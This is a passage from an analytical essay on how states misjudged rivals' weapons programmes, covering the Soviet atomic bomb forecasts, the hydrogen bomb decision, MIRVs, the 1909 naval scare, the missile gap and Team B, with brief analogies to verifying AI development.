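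Accounts differ on how far Iraq was bluffing. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam Hussein deliberately left some doubt about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran, while also trying to get sanctions lifted. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) gives less weight to bluffing and argues that Iraqi leaders feared the consequences of admitting past violations and struggled to make their own officials cooperate with inspectors. On either account, the doubt about Iraq's weapons made it easier for the analysts to believe what they already suspected.

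A state that secretly ended an AI project could show inspectors an empty data centre, but it would find it very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

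## What followed when states underrated a rival?

American officials misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb, partly because of Soviet secrecy. They also had good evidence that the bomb was coming soon, but discounted it because it conflicted with what they thought they knew about uranium.

### The American atomic monopoly

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could offer to share control of the technology, or keep its methods secret and go on building bombs alone. The longer the Soviet Union would need to catch up, the more attractive building alone was.

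The officials closest to the American atomic bomb project disagreed about how soon the Soviets could build their own. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, thought in 1944 that it could take three or four years. They hoped to forestall an arms race by exchanging scientific information freely, under an international organisation with access to every laboratory, factory and military site. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years and thought the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, the Interim Committee of senior officials tentatively adopted Byrnes's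 approach, though it also wanted political agreements with Moscow.

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of the forecasts Americans made in these years. Groves alone gave three different ranges in three months.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time the Soviets would need | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
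| Groves | October 1945 | 5–20 years, depending on effort | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | 5 years most probable, 2 at the earliest | 1953 (earliest 1950) |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Bush and Conant's forecast was a little too early if counted from 1944, but about right if counted from Hiroshima. Gordin points out that forecasters were also often vague about what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the physics, testing a device or possessing a stockpile. Many people kept saying "five years" as time passed, without noticing that their predicted date was moving.

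### Uranium and factories

Groves based his judgment partly on uranium supplies. In a secret memorandum that December, Groves (1945) reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He considered Soviet deposits far inferior and thought the Soviets probably couldn't use them unless they "completely disregarded" the cost.

Groves also doubted Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how he consulted the American companies that had built the Manhattan Project's plants. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant had let the machinery pound itself to pieces. The president of DuPont, whose plant made plutonium, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build one like it, even with the basic plans. The head of Westinghouse said they would need at least three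 years to build an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium, if German technicians helped. A vice-president of Union Carbide said they would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant, which separated uranium by another method.

These estimates don't support a forecast of 20 years. The plants offered alternative routes to a bomb, so a rival needed only one, and the relevant estimate was the shortest it could achieve. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and spies had supplied much of the information that DuPont's president thought the Soviets might lack. The Interim Committee drew a more reasonable conclusion from the same testimony. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the committee left convinced that the American lead in production facilities was three to ten years.

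### How the CIA arrived at 1953

In its first estimate, in October 1946, the CIA predicted that the Soviets would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts doubted the Soviets could do so before 1953, and in July 1948 they called mid-1953 the most probable date. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the projections became more precise but less accurate.

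The analysts had almost no direct information, so they based their estimate on the timing of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that, so the analysts treated January 1950, 31 months after June 1947, as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. They expected the shortage of uranium and Western export controls to delay the Soviets well beyond that date.

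Both Houghton and Steury criticise the use of American experience as a model, and it did mislead Groves about the factories, but it was surprisingly accurate as a timetable. The first Soviet reactor started running in December 1946. Adding the 31 months that the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The analysts went wrong because they didn't know how far the Soviets had already got, and then added years for a shortage that mattered less than they thought.

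American intelligence analysts had evidence of Soviet uranium production from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 an informant reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Pure calcium helps to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury says that so much of it could only have been for nuclear use. Wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's figures, and shipping documents showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

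The analysts noticed the conflict with their uranium figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys. They credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons in the ground, which they thought too little for a programme on the scale the calcium implied. They kept the geological figures and concluded that the programme was going badly. But Groves had put the practical minimum for an atomic project at about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so even on the CIA's figures the Soviets already had about five times what they needed to begin. The analysts had good reason to expect that scarce uranium would limit the number of Soviet bombs, but little reason to expect it to delay the first one.

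In 1948 the CIA decided that it had underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) therefore predicted a larger stockpile, of up to 20 bombs by 1955 if the first came in 1953. It did not change the most probable date of the first bomb, although the supposed uranium shortage had been a main reason for expecting it so late.

The British also expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, by January 1951, for much the same reason. British and American analysts exchanged atomic intelligence, as Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* (2007) describes, so the British estimate was not an independent check. Analysts in Washington repeated the 1953 estimate five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced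 the test to the public.

### Why the Soviets were faster

The Soviets had found usable ore in the Ural Mountains by 1946, and they took uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Their agents inside the Manhattan Project had sent home detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Groves knew more than most about this espionage, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

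Gordin thinks the obstacles Groves identified were real, and that the difficulty of getting uranium and the damage to industry slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. But he thinks Groves failed to account for Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs, send prospectors across Central Asia and seize factories from Eastern Europe. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), written two months after the test, also attributed the Soviets' success to the programme's top priority.

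Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, reports that among American institutions, only the Air Force got the date right. But the Air Force would carry the bombs in a war, so an early Soviet bomb strengthened its case for funding, while the Navy had an interest in a late one. The Air Force may have been right mainly because its interests favoured an early date.

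It is hard to say how much the error changed American policy. Groves's forecast made it easier to argue for relying on the monopoly, but someone who expected the monopoly to last only five years could also have supported Byrnes's policy. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. A more accurate forecast might not have saved that plan, but it would have given officials time to decide what to do when the monopoly ended. Instead, they made their next big decision within five months of learning that it had ended.

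### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. In autumn 1949 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, which Americans then called the "Super". The physicist Edward Teller and several influential allies, including Senator Brien McMahon, urged a crash programme to build one in response to the Soviet test.

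The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members' main objection was moral. They thought a weapon that could devastate hundreds of square miles would be useful mostly for killing civilians, and might become a weapon of genocide.

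They also argued that restraint would be safe. The majority wrote that it was by no means certain the Russians would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and that if they did and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in the minority, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke it. The committee also recommended making more atomic bombs and continuing research on boosting, which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

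Advocates of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets would eventually build one. They argued that if the United States held back, it would at best become a second-class power by choice, and they saw no moral difference between this weapon and others. Their argument had obvious appeal just after most official forecasts had overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. The President sided with them on 31 January 1950.

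The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952. It had the power of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, but it was less than a tenth as powerful and probably weaker than the largest American atomic bomb. They didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after Mike. People who mistook the 1953 bomb for a comparable weapon thought the Soviets had taken only nine months to respond.

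### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the project, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. *The Advisors* (York, 1976) draws on interviews, declassified documents and his own experience. His article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their device in August 1953. In his reconstruction, the Americans would have detected the test and started a crash programme of their own.

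The real programme took about 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. Had it started in August 1953, the same pace would have led to a test in the spring of 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been a little quicker, because by 1953 they would have had better computers and results from a boosting test. He then considered two possible dates for the Soviet weapon.

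| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In York's worst case, the Soviets would have led by about five months. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, because building a large number of usable weapons takes much longer than five months after a first test, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb for any target that needed one. In York's most probable case, the Soviets would have taken longer, because they would not have had the American Mike test to show them that a much better design existed, or its fallout to analyse.

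Later evidence supports some parts of York's account and weakens others. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a research note that disclosed further details of the Soviet tests, credits York with showing that the 1953 device was not a true hydrogen bomb. But Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* disputes the common view that the device was a dead end. Work on it may explain how the Soviets found the better design so soon, about a year later. If so, they depended less on Mike than York supposed, and his worst case was more likely than he thought. Veterans of the Soviet programme also deny that they learned the design from American fallout.

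The committee's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example looks weaker still. According to the research note, Soviet writers don't mention Truman's decision as a reason for their own programme, which domestic pressures seem to have driven. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This objection doesn't affect York's two cases, because both assume that the Soviets would have gone ahead.

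A more serious difficulty is that York's scenario gives the Americans a warning. They start their crash programme when they detect the 1953 device, more than two years before the true Soviet hydrogen bomb. If the Soviets had gone straight to the better design and given no earlier sign, the same 33 months would have run from November 1955 to August 1958. York also assumes that the Americans would have found the right design on schedule. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the crucial idea in 1951, during calculations for a test that was itself part of the response to the first Soviet bomb. Nobody can be sure that scientists in a later programme would have had the same idea as quickly.

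Even so, the United States could probably have waited without disaster. Historians estimate that in 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, so a three-year Soviet lead in one type of bomb would have frightened Americans without leaving them defenceless. York can't show that waiting would have achieved much, and he put the chance of its preventing hydrogen bombs at well below even. He was also judging with 20 years of hindsight. Truman couldn't know the Soviet dates, and a recent forecast he had was wrong by four years.

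### Multiple warheads

Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes York's broader conclusion that American policies had made weapons technology advance substantially faster than American security required. Multiple warheads are probably a better example of this than the hydrogen bomb.

In the 1960s American engineers developed missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. They called the system MIRV, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. The missile's last stage changes course slightly before releasing each warhead. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and deployed the three-warhead Minuteman III in 1970.

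Officials justified MIRV mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviets had begun to build interceptors around Moscow, and some American analysts feared that a second, larger network could also stop missiles, but that network turned out to be a defence against aircraft. Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) found that many parts of the American government wanted the system for different reasons, and that great uncertainty about Soviet activities helped its supporters.

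American officials recognized that the Soviets might be able to follow. In 1969 they were already arguing about whether a Soviet missile that released three warheads in tests could aim them separately. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird took this possibility more seriously than the CIA did. The Soviets began testing true MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them around 1975, about five years after the Americans. The more alarmed officials had therefore expected the Soviets to respond sooner than they did.

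What they underrated was how much the Soviets would gain by matching them. Soviet missiles were larger, so each could carry more warheads. If an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy missile silo, it needs

$$\text{missiles} = \frac{2 \times \text{silos}}{\text{warheads per missile}}$$

The United States had about 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missiles. To attack each silo with two warheads, the Soviets would have needed 2,000 single-warhead missiles, but only 200 missiles that carried ten warheads each. They eventually deployed about 300 SS-18s, which could carry ten.

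The American lead lasted only five years, and by the late 1970s many American officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of their land-based missiles. They spent years and a great deal of money on a new missile called MX and on schemes to hide or protect it. The fear was somewhat exaggerated, since American missile submarines would have survived such an attack and the CIA later reduced its estimate of the accuracy of another large Soviet missile. But even an exaggerated fear of such an attack can make a crisis more dangerous.

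The United States had a chance to stop before it deployed MIRVs. In April 1970 the Senate voted by a large majority for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment. At the arms talks that month, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let them run the tests they had not yet done. Neither side tried hard to find a compromise, and the 1972 agreement limited missiles but not the warheads on them. Henry Kissinger, who had been the president's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before the United States deployed them.

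A ban might not have held. The Soviets might have used it to catch up in secret research, and they had their own military reasons to want multiple warheads. But the Americans could have observed long-range flight tests from outside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets could hardly have trusted an untested system. So the best time to negotiate was probably before the first American tests in 1968, when neither side would have had to give up a lead.

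### The German count of Soviet divisions

A far smaller numerical error did much more damage to the country that made it. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, the German army command expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions. On 11 August the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had already identified 360.

German planners had concentrated on the existing Soviet army and paid too little attention to how quickly the Soviets could raise another. The Soviet Union called up about five million reservists in the first days of the war and sent new armies to the front all summer. Halder wrote that many of the new divisions were badly armed and led by German standards, but that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Soviets put up another dozen.

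How long an army lasts can depend heavily on how fast it replaces its losses. Suppose a hypothetical army starts with 200 divisions and loses 20 a week. It lasts 10 weeks if it raises no new divisions and 40 weeks if it raises 15 a week, though a perfect count on the first day would be the same in both cases.

Germany had planned to defeat the Soviet Union within a few months. In July 1941 Hitler was so confident that he ordered a shift in arms production from the army towards the air force and navy. His troops were still short of winter clothing when the Soviets counterattacked near Moscow in December. The German general Heinz Guderian later claimed that Hitler had told him in August that he would not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's figures for Soviet tanks. Guderian may have written this to protect his reputation, and Hitler might have invaded for ideological reasons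 even if he had believed the figures.

### Comparing the errors

The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm that follows. In July 1948 the CIA expected the Soviets to need five more years to build an atomic bomb, and they needed 13 months. Germany's count of Soviet forces was too low by less than half. The CIA's error left the United States surprised but still far ahead. Germany, however, had committed most of its army to a short war and had no good alternative when the war ran long. The General Advisory Committee also underrated the Soviets, who built a hydrogen bomb in six years. Its advice still mostly held up because it relied on atomic bombs the United States already had.

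Analysts had good reason to count uranium and divisions, but they used the counts to answer the wrong question. The supply of uranium limited how many bombs the Soviets could build more than how soon they could build the first. Figures for Huawei's chip output have a similar limitation. The Germans' count described the army they would meet in June, but not the one in December.

Groves and the German planners also paid too little attention to how hard a frightened rival would work. This mistake is a particular danger when judging the response to a unilateral move, because the move itself gives the rival a reason to try harder. Groves understood this in principle. He told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how all-out their effort was. His figure for an all-out effort implied a bomb in 1950, only about a year later than the Soviets actually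 built one. But a month later he told the Senate that 20 years was more likely than 15.

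## What followed when states overrated a rival?

In the earlier worked example, a leader that overrated its rival stayed put and missed a gain. Twentieth-century governments that overrated a rival usually built more weapons instead, and built them sooner, because they feared the rival was about to overtake them.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German shipyards

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Britain had far more of the older battleships than any other country, but *Dreadnought* made them much less valuable, and Germany could compete by building the new type. Other navies were already planning similar ships, so Britain probably sped up the change more than it caused it.

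The British still expected to stay ahead because their shipyards were faster. If a rival ordered more ships, Britain could order even more and finish them first, despite starting later. Its security depended on responding quickly. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how the Admiralty, which ran the navy, watched foreign shipyards for signs that Britain was losing this advantage. Its attachés in Berlin toured the German yards, and the estimates in London rose.

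| Estimate by | Date | What German yards could build |
|---|---|---|
| Reginald Allenby, naval attaché | September 1905 | 10 battleships in five years, at four private yards |
| Philip Dumas, naval attaché | October 1906 | 9 battleships and 3 large cruisers in 33 months |
| Edmond Slade, head of naval intelligence | July 1908 | 8 or 9 battleships a year, each taking 30 to 36 months |

In May 1908 the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six a year, each taking two years.

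The main constraint was the supply of heavy guns and their mountings, which took longer to make than the ship that carried them. Germany got most of its heavy guns from the Krupp works at Essen. Dumas learned in 1907 that Krupp was building two huge new workshops for government orders, and Slade thought Krupp would easily keep pace with the shipyards once the new plant was working. H. H. Mulliner, the manager of a British ordnance company, had been sending the Admiralty similar warnings since 1906. His company stood to gain if the navy believed him, and a senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

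### How a capacity became a forecast

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned contracts for two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. The Admiralty also relied on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now a senior manager at the arms company Vickers. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked across the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which goes into armour and guns, for half a year's work, about as much as the main British arms companies used in a year. The Admiralty trusted Dawson more than Mulliner, although Vickers also sold ships and guns to the navy.

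Most of this evidence was accurate. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price, and that one yard had started work to avoid dismissing its men.

Until then, British naval intelligence had distinguished what Germany could build from what it would build, and the attachés' reports had caused little alarm. The early contracts looked like proof of intention, and officials began to treat the capacity figures as a guide to German plans. Slade wrote in his diary that Germany intended to lay down eight ships in little more than a year, about as many as he thought its yards could manage. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Foreign Secretary he had no doubt that Germany meant to build to its full capacity.

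Germany's published schedule implied 13 ships of the new type by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now thought Germany would probably have 17 by then and might have 21, against 18 for Britain, but Germany had only 10.

The Admiralty was right about when the Germans started but underestimated how long they would take. Slade thought an early start could let Germany finish its ships in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. At 24 months, a ship begun in November 1908 would have been ready in November 1910. At 38 months, it would not have been ready until January 1912. The early start brought completion forward by five months at most, while the error about building time was about 14 months.

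The attachés had seen modern yards and well-run workshops but not what slowed production. The German navy office made hasty design changes and inspected parts late, and the combine with a near-monopoly on armour rarely delivered on time. Seligmann finds little sign that the Admiralty knew about either problem.

### Eight battleships instead of four

The opposition demanded that the government order eight battleships at once. The government planned to order four and asked for the power to order four more. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey defended this plan in Parliament on 29 March (Hansard, 1909). Germany had told him that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 ships until the end of 1912. Grey believed this, but pointed out that intentions could change and that Germany could stockpile gun mountings without breaking its word.

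Grey's answer was to increase Britain's capacity before ordering the ships. The Admiralty had arranged for manufacturers to enlarge their plant for gun mountings within months, so that it could order a batch later, when it would know more about German designs, and still get it quickly. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, because it shortened Britain's response time without committing it to ships it might not need.

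He also suggested that the two admiralties exchange figures on their shipbuilding progress, since he saw no other way to end the suspicions completely. But he added that a lack of information could itself be a reason to build, because the government would give national safety the benefit of the doubt. Under that rule, German secrecy would lead Britain to build more ships, much as German shipbuilding would.

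By July the forecast of 17 ships looked weaker, but McKenna had found other reasons to build and committed the government to the extra four ships. Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* (1909) records that he relied partly on new Italian and Austrian programmes. He also said that Germany had laid down eleven large armoured ships in three years and Britain only eight.

McKenna was slow to abandon the forecast completely. In March 1910 a member of Parliament asked him whether he still expected 17 ships. He replied that 13 were complete or under construction and that Germany was due to lay down four more (Hansard, 1910). Two weeks later the government told another member that it could not check the official German completion dates.

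In February 1911 McKenna explained the error. He had taken Germany's unusually large first payments for its ships as a sign of faster building, but the ships were just more expensive. Hansard (1911) also records his claim that he publicly corrected the forecast in the debate of 29 March 1909, 13 days after making it. If so, the government ordered the last four ships after its minister had dropped the forecast that first justified them.

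David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who had to find the money, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". Seligmann shows that this was unfair and that the Admiralty sincerely believed the reports. McKenna had taken office as an opponent of naval spending and risked his career by changing sides. Winston Churchill, who had thought four ships enough, later wrote that he had been right about the figures but wrong about the danger from Germany. Britain was glad to have the eight ships in the war that began in 1914. But the forecast was for 1912, and most of the eight were not ready by that spring.

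### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. According to HistoryNet, German uranium research began two years before the American work, and when the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and many Allied scientists were refugees who knew how good German physics was.

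Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Fear that Germany had a head start later helped persuade American officials to fund several routes to a bomb at once instead of waiting to see which was best. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

The Germans had meanwhile given up on building a bomb during the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised their research into a large industrial programme. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans did that December.

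The Allies struggled to tell whether Germany had a large bomb programme because most of the evidence also fitted a small research project. A few tons of heavy water could serve either. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large programme, but General Groves wanted proof. He created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, documents and people.

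In November 1944 the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the team's scientific work, found their papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his conclusion that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. He reached it eight months before the first American test.

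The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, and the United States had already built most of the expensive factories. Officials who stopped the project would have had to explain to Congress why they had spent so much during a war and produced nothing. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone.

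Starting the Manhattan Project was probably reasonable, even though the fear of a German bomb was exaggerated. Such a bomb would have been so disastrous that even a small chance of one justified a large effort to guard against it. But nobody had decided in advance what to do if the fear proved false, and by the time the evidence showed that it was, the people in charge had other reasons to continue.

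Houghton contrasts this success in assessing Germany with the American failure to foresee the Soviet bomb of 1949. In Germany, Allied troops could enter the laboratories and read the files, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 Western attachés at an air show near Moscow saw many more of the new Soviet heavy bombers, which they called Bisons, than they had expected. In the usual account, ten flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so that 18 aircraft looked like 28. Some American projections then predicted that the Soviets would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. The analysts had assumed that the factories would reach and sustain high output, but the Soviets were less interested in these bombers than they thought.

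The Air Force and its supporters in Congress warned of a "bomber gap", and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. That July the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began photographing Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed few Bisons. The CIA cut its estimates over the next two years, and by 1960 the Soviets had fewer than 200 heavy bombers. The United States had many more, as well as a large force of medium bombers at home and overseas.

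### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. According to CIA (1975), a retrospective, American agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. The retrospective dates the start of the dispute to this estimate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting about how many missiles his factories were producing.

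In 1960 the American agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have on launchers (CIA, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961).

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy projection | 50 | 200 |
| CIA projection | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force projection | 200 | 700 |
| Later American estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

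Even the lowest projection was at least twice the later estimate for 1961 and almost twice the later estimate for 1963. The later estimate for 1961 was probably still too high, since historians now count only four to six Soviet launchers.

The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and slow to fuel, and each one needed a huge launch pad. Khrushchev deployed a handful and waited for a better design. He put more effort into medium-range missiles that could reach Europe. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply cut the estimated number of ICBMs but found strong support for the earlier estimate of medium-range missiles. The analysts had therefore been roughly right about how many missiles the Soviets could build, but had expected too many of them to be ICBMs.

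President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because U-2 pilots had not found the missile sites that a large force would need. His critics replied that the aircraft had photographed only a small part of a very large country. A simple calculation shows how much an empty set of photographs can prove. If the photographs cover a share *c* of the area where sites might be, and the *n* sites are scattered at random, the chance of seeing none is

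$$P(\text{no site seen}) = (1-c)^n$$

If the photographs covered 10% of the area and sites were scattered at random, they would miss all of five sites 59% of the time, but all of 50 sites only 0.5% of the time. So finding no sites, even with poor coverage, is strong evidence against a large force but only weak evidence against a small one. However, sites are not scattered at random. If the Soviets had put them where the U-2 rarely flew, the chance of missing them all would have been much higher.

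The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and the flights over their territory ended. Satellites began returning photographs that August, but it took about a year to cover enough of the country. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile programme was in trouble. The official estimate in June 1961 was still 50 to 100 missile launchers. An intelligence memorandum of September 1961 said that figure was probably too high and noted that the agencies' estimates ran from "a few" to 125. The official figure fell to 10 to 25 later that month.

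By then the supposed gap had influenced the 1960 election. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it, while Eisenhower refused to publish the photographs that would have supported his denials. Early in 1961 Kennedy's administration sped up two missile programmes, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on submarines.

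A false estimate of Soviet strength helped start the expansion of the American missile force, but other interests kept it going after the estimate was corrected. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the supposed missile gap had disappeared, when some White House advisers thought far fewer would do. The Air Force wanted many more than 1,000, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had to propose a number that Congress would accept. McNamara was therefore only partly right when he said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

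### Team B

The Soviets expanded their missile force rapidly in the later 1960s and passed the United States in ICBMs around 1970. American agencies underestimated this expansion year after year, perhaps because the missile gap had embarrassed them. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published an account of these errors and accused the agencies of systematically underestimating the Soviets. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted independent experts to examine the agencies' secret evidence. One CIA director resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976.

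Three outside panels covered Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the strategic objectives panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz. In its report, Team B acknowledged that its members had been known beforehand for taking a sombre view of the Soviet threat.

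Team B argued that CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but neglected what the Soviets wanted them for, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviets wanted superiority rather than parity, intended to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and might soon be strong enough to take greater risks.

Many of Team B's specific claims fared badly. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, much more slowly than the agency had thought. Team B also found no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines without listening for them, and suggested that they might therefore have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing. Analysts of Iraq's weapons later treated missing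 evidence in much the same way.

Team B was right that some official estimates had been too low, and documents that emerged after the Cold War confirm that Soviet commanders planned seriously for nuclear war. But those plans don't show that they expected to win, and Soviet leaders seem to have been deeply afraid of such a war. The official estimates were not much better. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies had overestimated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation in almost every year since 1974. People still disagree about how far Team B caused these overestimates. The official estimate written alongside its report was gloomier than earlier ones, but the CIA officials responsible denied that Team B had changed their minds.

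### Would better methods have helped?

A competing team can expose weak assumptions, but Team B worked from much the same evidence as the CIA, and its members mostly agreed with each other. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 criticised the team's lack of balance. A second outside team with a less alarming view would have made the exercise more useful, because the CIA would then have had to explain why it rejected both views.

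The missile gap shows another limit of competition. The agencies disagreed in 1960, and the Army and Navy were the closest, but nobody could reliably tell in advance which agency to believe. Averaging the three projections for mid-1961 gives 133, which is much less accurate than the lowest one. Averaging helps when some forecasters are too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error they all share.

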